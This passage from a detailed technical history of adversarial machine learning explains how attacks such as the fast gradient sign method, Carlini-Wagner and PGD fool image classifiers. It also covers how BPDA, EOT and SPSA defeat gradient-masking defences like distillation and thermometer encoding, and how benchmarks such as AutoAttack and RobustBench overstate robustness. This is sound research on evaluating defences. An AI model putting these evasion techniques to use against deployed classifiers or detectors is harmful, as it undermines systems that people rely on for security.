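The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see the detector's parameters and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this work with first showing that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion.

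### From a long search to a single step

In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to minimise their weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss. This algorithm chooses better steps by comparing successive gradients to estimate how the sum curves. On AlexNet, a large network for classifying photographs, their adversarial examples differed from the originals by an average of 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square), less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

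L-BFGS gives up the guarantee of a smallest change but still takes many gradient computations per image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced these to one. Their fast gradient sign method fixes the budget ε under the ℓ∞ norm and treats the loss as if it were a straight line near x. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

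Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each pixel contributes its own term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose each change separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In one formula:

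δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Suppose the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε is 0.1. The step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted increase in the loss is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.08. The largest step within the budget in the direction of the gradient itself is (0.04, −0.1, 0.02). Its predicted increase is only 0.008 + 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.06, because it doesn't use the full budget for the first and third pixels.

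The same sum explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every slope is 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. Changing one pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss adds 0.005, and changing all 784 this way adds 3.92. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.14 in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from this that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear models, rather than because they are so non-linear, as others had suspected.

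The method is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6 percent without the attack and 99 percent under attack with ε = 0.25. For neural networks the method is only an approximation, but it was effective against those of 2014. With the same ε on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it caused an error rate of 99.9 percent for a linear classifier with ten classes and 89.4 percent for a maxout network, a type of neural network then in use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 percent of the attacked images at ε = 0.1.

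A budget of 0.25 is large, at a quarter of the full brightness range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. Goodfellow and colleagues defend using 0.25 on MNIST by arguing that its images are essentially black and white, so people can still read digits altered by this much.

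The attack's success does not show that their explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on piecewise linear networks. If it held, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece. They lay on different pieces, and the networks were considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But the attack can work without exact linearity, because the small effects still add up if enough slopes keep their sign over the distance ε.

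### Changing only a few pixels

The fast gradient sign method typically changes every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to change as few pixels as possible, each by any amount, which is the ℓ0 version of the problem. They also wanted the model to give a specific wrong label, called the target.

Their attack first computes how the output for each class changes with each pixel. It then looks for pixels that raise the target's output and lower the combined output of the other classes, and scores each by multiplying the two effects. Papernot and colleagues call the list of scores a saliency map. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack considers pairs. In one of their examples, brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes at 0.1. Brightening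 a second pixel lowers the target at 0.5 and the other classes at 6. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair raises the target at 4.5 and lowers the other classes at 5.9, for a score of 26.55. The attack changes the highest-scoring pair to full brightness, recomputes the rates, and repeats until the model gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

On handwritten digits, the attack reached the target class 97.10 percent of the time and changed an average of 4.02 percent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each image took less than a second. The search is greedy and never reverses a choice, so it may change more pixels than necessary. Searching over larger groups of pixels might give better results, but even pairs take a lot of computation because each image has 306,936 of them.

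Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should do worse on larger networks. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could not run it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, because searching pairs would have required about 2^36 operations per step.

### Choosing what to minimise

Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest-change problem and asked which formula a gradient search should minimise. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they combined the size of the change with a penalty for not yet having reached the target label. For the ℓ2 norm the problem reads:

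minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

In this formula f is the penalty, not the classifier, and it must be zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They tried seven penalties on 1,000 cases. The best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples, and the worst was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. For their attack they picked a penalty that uses the logits, the raw scores Z that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities:

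f(x′) = max(highest Z among the other labels − Z of the target, 0)

If the correct label has a score of 6 and the target 4, the penalty is 2. Once the target has the highest score, the penalty is 0, leaving only the size of the change to minimize.

Carlini and Wagner argue that some penalties work poorly because it is hard to find a constant c that suits the whole search. The final probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image but respond strongly near the boundary. In one measurement, the average slope was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search then moves it quickly toward the target label without limiting the size of the change. Logits reduce this problem because they change almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, with a correlation above 0.9. This is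 compatible with the many separate pieces that the 2019 study found, since a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall.

The rest of the method deals with practical obstacles.

- To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w.
- To choose c, it looks for the smallest value that still produces the target label, by repeatedly narrowing the range.
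- To avoid a poor local optimum, it starts from several random points near the original image.
- After the search, it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of a real image. If the rounding spoils the result, it repairs the image by changing one pixel at a time.

The smallest working c gave a change within 5 percent of optimal in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent of cases. "Optimal" here means the best result the same attack achieved with any c, not the true minimum, which nobody knew.

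Carlini and Wagner also built versions of the attack for the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. The table shows the average size of the change when the target was a random wrong label. An attack could count as successful regardless of the size of its change, and the averages leave out failures.

| Attack | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ0 | pixels changed | 16 | 13 | 410 |
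| Saliency map, better of two versions | pixels changed | 45 | 58 | could not run |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ | largest change | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign | largest change | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99% success) |
| Fast gradient sign | largest change | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51% success) | 0.064 (2% success) |

On MNIST, the saliency-map attack changed about three times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on CIFAR-10 more than four times as many. It may have exceeded the minimum by even more, because their attack may not have found the smallest changes either. Carlini and Wagner also compared their attack with DeepFool, using the ℓ2 norm to measure the changes. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps toward the nearest decision boundary under that approximation, and repeats. When any wrong label counted as success, DeepFool's changes were about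 1.6 times as large as those of their attack on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's results include an exception to their claim that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. For the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in smaller steps, needed a maximum change of 0.0078, while their attack needed 0.0092. A search that usually does better can still do worse on particular problems, so later evaluations combine several attacks.

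Carlini and Wagner's attacks were much slower than the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step per image. In their comparison of penalties, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes, which would hardly hinder a real attacker. Their attacks also succeeded every time against a defence that had stopped earlier attacks by making the gradients they followed vanish.

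### Many small steps within a budget

Mądry and colleagues returned to the fixed-budget problem in 2017. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step:

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α·sign(∇L(x^t, y)))

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
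3. Move any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat a set number of times, and if desired start again from another random point.

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 0.50, a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. If the random start puts it at 0.53 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved surface, which a single step can't. The attack isn't designed to find the smallest change, and it may stop at a local maximum.

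Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack mainly in order to train against it. They looked for the parameters that minimise the largest loss possible within the budget, averaged over the training examples. This problem is nested, like the attack on SVMs, but here the attack is the inner problem and the defender's training is the outer one. If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly and make the largest loss small enough, no permitted change would fool the model. When a heuristic attack replaces the exact solution, training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds.

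Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a maxout network against their fast gradient sign method, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8 brightness steps. The table shows their results.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under fast gradient sign | Under PGD, 20 steps |
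| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained against the single-step attack did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that this attack produces. A test using only that attack would have made the network look almost perfectly robust, but PGD fooled it on every image within the same budget.

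A stronger attack with a better search could lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy below 45.8 percent, just as PGD had lowered 95.1 percent to zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that this was unlikely.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Madry et al. took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each one until the loss stopped rising. They tested both networks with ordinary training and networks trained against PGD.

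For each image and network, the final loss values were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. They should have been spread out if the loss surface had many poor local maxima and a few excellent ones. The researchers found that the end points of the searches lay about as far apart as random points in the region, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The surface therefore had many separate maxima of about the same height.

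Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. Such attacks are called first-order, and they describe PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, also kept 46.8 percent accuracy when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's objective, almost the same as when it used cross-entropy. Their MNIST network classified 98.8 percent of unaltered images correctly and at least 89.3 percent under every attack they tried with a budget of 0.3. These results support the idea that robustness to PGD carries over to other gradient attacks, but they tried only a handful, all of which existed when they trained the networks.

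### From similar maxima to a universal attacker

The restart experiment is good evidence about what a random start usually leads to, but much weaker evidence about the highest loss within the budget. If none of 100,000 independent starts reaches a higher maximum, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. That fraction would leave little room for a higher maximum in one or two dimensions, but it leaves a great deal in 784.

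Random starts can easily miss a set of starting points that is large in every direction. Suppose that all the starting points that lead to a much higher maximum form a box that spans 98 percent of the permitted range of every pixel. With 784 pixels, the box's share of the whole region is 0.98^784, or about one part in 7.6 million. A hundred thousand random starts would all miss it with a probability of about 99 percent. Nobody has shown that real networks have such boxes, and the regions that lead to a maximum could have any shape.

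Restarts also helped in the researchers' own tests on MNIST. PGD reduced their network's accuracy to 91.8 percent with one start of 100 steps, and to 89.3 percent with 20 starts. The extra starts therefore found errors that the single start had missed on 2.5 percent of the test images. The final losses measured in the restart experiment can be close together even when some correspond to right answers and others to wrong ones.

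Searches can also reach similar final values because the surface is flat, so each search ends near its starting value. The neural networks in the PDF experiment had such flat regions, and repeated searches there would have failed with similar final values. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise well above its starting level before it levelled off, so their networks were not flat in this way. The similarity of the final values alone could not have ruled out flatness, and some later defences that hide gradients make networks falsely appear robust in this way.

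The way the loss levels off does not show how robust a model is either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small clothing-image classifiers, using 3,000 images for each network. The loss levelled off before the last step, and networks trained against PGD had similar average loss curves even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. Durgule used PGD to measure robust accuracy too, so the study compares different measurements from the same attack rather than comparing PGD with the true worst case.

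The conjecture also does not cover attackers who don't use gradients. In the toy model, an attacker who tested both ends of the permitted range found the error that the slope led away from. Mądry and colleagues expected attacks without access to the network's gradients to be weaker, and in their tests these attacks were. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 64.2 percent of examples correctly when the examples were made on an independently trained copy. But all their black-box attacks were transferred from another network in this way, so the tests did not cover attackers who search by queries alone. The tests also did not cover exact methods, which are slow but can find a maximum wherever it lies. From 2017 on, researchers used such methods on small networks to measure how much gradient attacks miss.

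Mądry and colleagues state several of these limits themselves. They write that their experiments do not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value", and claim only that first-order methods have difficulty finding them. In an appendix they acknowledge that PGD converges to local maxima and cannot compute the global maximum. They call the result for CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory".

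"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) justifies restricting the attacker by comparison with cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker can perform only a polynomial amount of computation. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the restriction seem better justified than it is. The cryptographic assumption covers every polynomial-time method, including those nobody has invented, while the paper's assumption covers only gradient-based methods, chosen because people trained neural networks with them at the time.

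They also invited others to prove them wrong through a public *mnist challenge*, which accepted attacks on the MNIST network until May 2022. They kept the network's parameters secret at first, then released them in October 2017. A public challenge is a sensible way to test an argument of this kind because it adds searches that the defence's designers did not think of. Like the restarts, though, it can refute the conjecture but cannot prove it.

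PGD became the standard test of defences, and some later papers described it less cautiously than Mądry and colleagues had. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation, which goes beyond their conjecture about other first-order attacks. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) reports that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary" and that a network trained against it is robust to any first-order attack, although the paper also proposes a stronger first-order attack.

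## 2016 to 2026: failed attacks mistaken for robust models

One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues tested had 95.1 percent accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 0 percent under PGD. It would have looked robust to anyone who ran only the first attack. Researchers made this mistake many times in the following years, often with attacks that worked well against other models. Usually the defence had disrupted the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples.

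### Hiding the gradient

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain the problem with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* An image classifier can output probabilities, for example 99.9 percent airplane and 0.1 percent cat. A tiny change to the image shifts these numbers slightly, and the attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. Suppose the owner then makes the model output only its top label, "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before.

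Researchers call this gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot note that an attacker can get around it by attacking a smooth substitute model. They also report that some defences mask gradients by accident. Adversarial examples made using another model often fooled the defended one even when a direct attack had failed.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, was one of these defences. The defender trains a network on ordinary labels, then uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities, such as 95 percent dog and 5 percent cat. The defender then trains a second network, usually of the same design, on those probabilities. Distillation appeared to work well, cutting the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, according to Carlini and Wagner.

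The attacks failed largely because of a setting called the temperature, T. To turn raw scores into probabilities, the network divides each score by T, raises e to the result, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Distillation uses a high T during training, such as 100, and sets it back to 1 afterwards. The network learns scores large enough to give clear answers after division by 100, then uses them at full size once training is over.

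If an ordinary network scores two labels 6 and 4, the second has a probability of about 12 percent. A distilled network might score them 600 and 400, which gives the second label a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero as well. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, both L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method therefore stopped without making progress.

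Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw scores, where the difference between 600 and 400 still has a usable gradient. It succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than an undefended network required. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient would also have undone most of the defense's effect.

The choice of loss mattered again in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. When attacked using the most obvious loss function, many of the detectors looked significantly more robust than they were.

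### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018 most designers of defences were testing them against iterative attacks such as PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked whether this had solved the problem. They examined nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued, without offering a proof, that its method withstood white-box attackers.

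Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on perturbation size and model access that each paper had specified. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute their claims. The table shows four of the seven that relied on masked gradients.

| Defence | What it does | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
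| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image first | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image toward what a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% |

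Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At 0.71, the seventh digit jumps to 1. Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally to get its answer but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a step that barely alters the image, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step were absent. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many iterations.

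Randomised defences need a different attack. A gradient computed for one random resizing of an image may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws. This technique is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The resizing defence's designers had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

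The thermometer result also shows that masking can make a network less robust. Under the new attack, the network kept 30 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding. The defenders had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with a similar one from a generative model. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that a perfect version of this defence would have left unchanged, but the real, imperfect version altered them. A second attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time.

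### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
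- A much larger budget does not produce many more successes.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box attack is a poor one. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported such a result. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80 percent.

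These signs can reveal a bad test, but a bad test may show none of them. In the toy model with a budget of 0.35, errors fill about 7 percent of the permitted range, so random sampling would quickly find one and show that the slope attack had failed. But in an image with hundreds of pixels, 100,000 random points can easily miss every error, just as 100,000 random starts of PGD could miss a higher maximum.

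Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs of gradient masking might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat them as a sufficient test. Based on work on defences that inject random noise into a network, they argue that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of masking.

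### True risk and measured risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a more general account of the problem in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). In simplified form, the true risk is the share of inputs for which some permitted change causes an error. The measured risk is the share for which a given attack finds one. Therefore:

true risk = measured risk + share of inputs whose errors the attack misses

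A defense can lower the measured risk by lowering the true risk or just by making the attack miss a larger share of the errors. Reported accuracy improves in both cases, so training or selecting models by that number does not favor real improvements. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the measured risk was 20 percent under the designers' attack, but the true risk was at least 70 percent, so the attack missed errors on at least half of all inputs.

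To find such cases, Uesato and colleagues attacked models without using their gradients. They used SPSA, which picks a random direction in which every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, measures the loss a short way forward and a short way back, and uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many directions gives a rough gradient. Because SPSA only measures losses, it can cross jumps and flat stretches that stop an ordinary gradient attack. It reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to nearly zero.

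Researchers still check for gradient masking by comparing gradient-free attacks with gradient-based ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on many classifiers for small images. PGD was stronger on all but one type, and the paper concludes that only that type masks its gradients. This conclusion is too firm for the other types, because most of the tests averaged only 16 random directions on images with 784 pixels. Even on a perfectly smooth loss, such an estimate typically points about 82 degrees away from the true gradient, and an estimate at 90 degrees would be useless. An attack this weak can expose severe masking, but it would probably do worse than PGD even if mild masking made many of PGD's attacks fail.

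### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues thought that anyone proposing a defence had to try such an attack on it, and other researchers largely agreed. The share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

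In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences and broke all of them. Most of the defences had already been tested with attacks adapted to them, but the designers had often stopped too early or used a technique that did not suit the defence. Tramèr and colleagues mostly succeeded with simpler attacks, each designed around the component that made the defence hard to attack.

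One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. As the image changes, the network keeps different values, so the loss jumps repeatedly and its slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the general trend from the loss at many nearby points. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16 percent.

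"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. When the designers of a defence report that their adaptive attack failed, readers must therefore judge how hard and how cleverly the designers tried, given that they had good reason to hope it would fail.

### A checklist for evaluations

Several groups responded with ways to make a failed attack more informative. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a checklist for designers of defenses. They recommend that designers state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, release their code and trained models, and try an adaptive attack. Designers should also try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that transfers examples from another model. They should run each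 attack until more iterations stop helping, and increase the allowed perturbation until accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

These steps catch common mistakes. If an attack stops after ten iterations while the loss is still rising, running it longer will reveal the problem. An attack with a faulty gradient will often fail even with an unlimited budget. But a search can converge fully and still end at a local optimum, and an attack that succeeds with a huge budget may still miss the rare errors within a small one. The most important step, designing an adaptive attack, depends on skill, so two evaluations can complete the same steps and differ greatly in strength.

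### AutoAttack

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. It runs four fixed attacks that need no tuning, so a defense's designer can't weaken the test by choosing bad settings.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.
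- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, which depends only on the relative sizes of the raw scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest successful change, where the two APGD attacks look for the most damage within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that makes the model less sure of the correct label.

The second loss deals with the problem that had made attacks on distilled networks fail. It divides the correct label's lead over the next label by the gap between the first and third highest scores, then makes the result negative. If the correct label scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, the lead becomes 200 and the gap 500, so the loss is still −0.4.

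An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so attacks that fail on different images complement each other. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60 percent, but together they give 30 percent.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack's four component attacks do not contribute equally on every model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of them, FAB, because it was much weaker than the others on the models tested. This saves time, but an attack that adds nothing on familiar models may matter on an unusual one.

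AutoAttack prevents designers from picking a weak attack to test their own defence, and it makes results comparable. But it runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it cannot be adaptive, and a designer can keep adjusting a defence until it happens to resist them.

### What RobustBench shows

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers accept that adaptive attacks are useful but point out that nobody can standardise them, so they restrict which models may enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same input, and run no optimisation of its own before answering. These rules roughly exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had found to disrupt gradients. The organisers also flag results that look unreliable and publish a lower figure when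 somebody finds a better attack.

In 2026 the main ranking, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, had 98 entries, the newest from 2024 according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The best model kept 73.71 percent accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 44.04 percent, a little below the 45.8 percent they had measured with 20-step PGD in 2017, so their claim about later gradient attacks has held up fairly well for their own network. Near the bottom, four defences kept less than 2 percent.

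The ranking lists both a proven lower bound and an attack result for one network. Its designers can prove a robust accuracy of at least 32.24 percent, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. For nearly all the other entries, the ranking lists only the attack result.

Some RobustBench entries show how AutoAttack can go wrong. Their designers added a component to an already robust network to make it more robust. RobustBench lists both the original and the extended network for CIFAR-10, and it lists another such pair for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced a network.

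| Added component | Data | Original network, best known | Extended network, AutoAttack | Extended network, best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

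All four extended networks look more robust than the originals under AutoAttack, but less robust under the best known attack. MeanSparse creates flat stretches by replacing values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself, and BPDA restored a usable slope. For the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, the attackers made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the extended one, as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment.

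The table shows that the apparent gains under AutoAttack were not evidence of greater robustness. It doesn't prove that the additions made the networks weaker, because all the figures are upper bounds and researchers may not have attacked the original networks with equal care. In the first row, the difference is only 0.61 percentage points, or 61 of the 10,000 test images.

AutoAttack can also miss many errors. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5 percent accuracy, but restarting Square Attack 30 times and running APGD-CE once reduced this to 7.4 percent.

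*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large and easy to detect on CIFAR-10's small images, and that results on these images carry over poorly to larger ones. If so, the ranking would be weak evidence of how robust systems in use are, even if it used a perfect attack within this limit.

### Looking inside a failed attack

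*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, proposed examining the search itself. It defined six indicators that a program can compute while an attack runs, each with a suggested repair. Some detect missing gradients or predictions that change erratically between nearby points. Another detects a search that stopped while the loss was still improving.

One indicator, called silent success, detects a simple programming mistake. Suppose an attack runs for 100 steps, fools the model at step 60, and then moves on to a point that the model classifies correctly. If the program checks only the last point, it reports that the attack failed. Keeping the best point found during the run fixes this.

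The six indicators can show that a particular search went wrong and suggest why. If none of them is triggered, the known faults are absent, but the search may still have ended at a local optimum. A smooth search also doesn't mean that the network is robust. Durgule found that the agreement in direction between successive PGD gradients is as poor a guide to robustness as the shape of the loss curve.

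### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues devised a direct test of an attack's strength in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They alter the defended network slightly so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. Most of the network stays the same, but a small classifier replaces its final layer. This classifier gives one label to the image and its close surroundings, and a different label to at least one chosen point within the budget. They then run the attack on the altered network. Since an adversarial example exists for every image, any failure to find one is due to a weakness in the attack.

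They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences that other researchers had already broken. Eleven of the evaluations failed it, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. The designers could have used the test to learn before publication that their evaluations were inadequate, without anyone first inventing the stronger attack.

If an attack scores poorly on the planted errors, it is too weak to support any claim about robustness. A good score shows that the attack can get through the parts of the defence that remain in place and find errors of the planted kind, but it could still miss the real network's errors if they are rarer or lie where the search seldom goes. The defences in the two evaluations that passed were both vulnerable.

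### The same mistake in 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of tools for testing robustness, describes gradient masking as a still unresolved problem. It cites a recent case involving diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Some defences use such a model to clean each image before classification, and the usual software computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning steps. The review finds no single test procedure that covers ordinary, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

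The problem has also appeared in privacy research. A model inversion attack uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct recognisable images of the people in its training data. The attacker searches the inputs of an image generator for a face that the classifier assigns to a chosen person. Researchers designing defences had mostly tested them against one standard attack with its published settings.

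Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the standard attack in two simple ways, replacing its loss function and making its initial steps ten times larger. On one set of faces and one type of network, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent for a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1 to 87.3 percent for another called Trap-MID. Without any defence, the share was 82.3 percent under the standard attack and 96.9 percent under the strongest attack. The defences still reduced leakage, but by much less than they had appeared to under the standard attack. On a second set of faces, the share for NegLS rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 percent.

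In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained one model to rely on patterns that people can't see. The new attack made almost no difference to this model. It leaked little because it had learned few recognisable features, but this also made it very easy to fool with adversarial examples.

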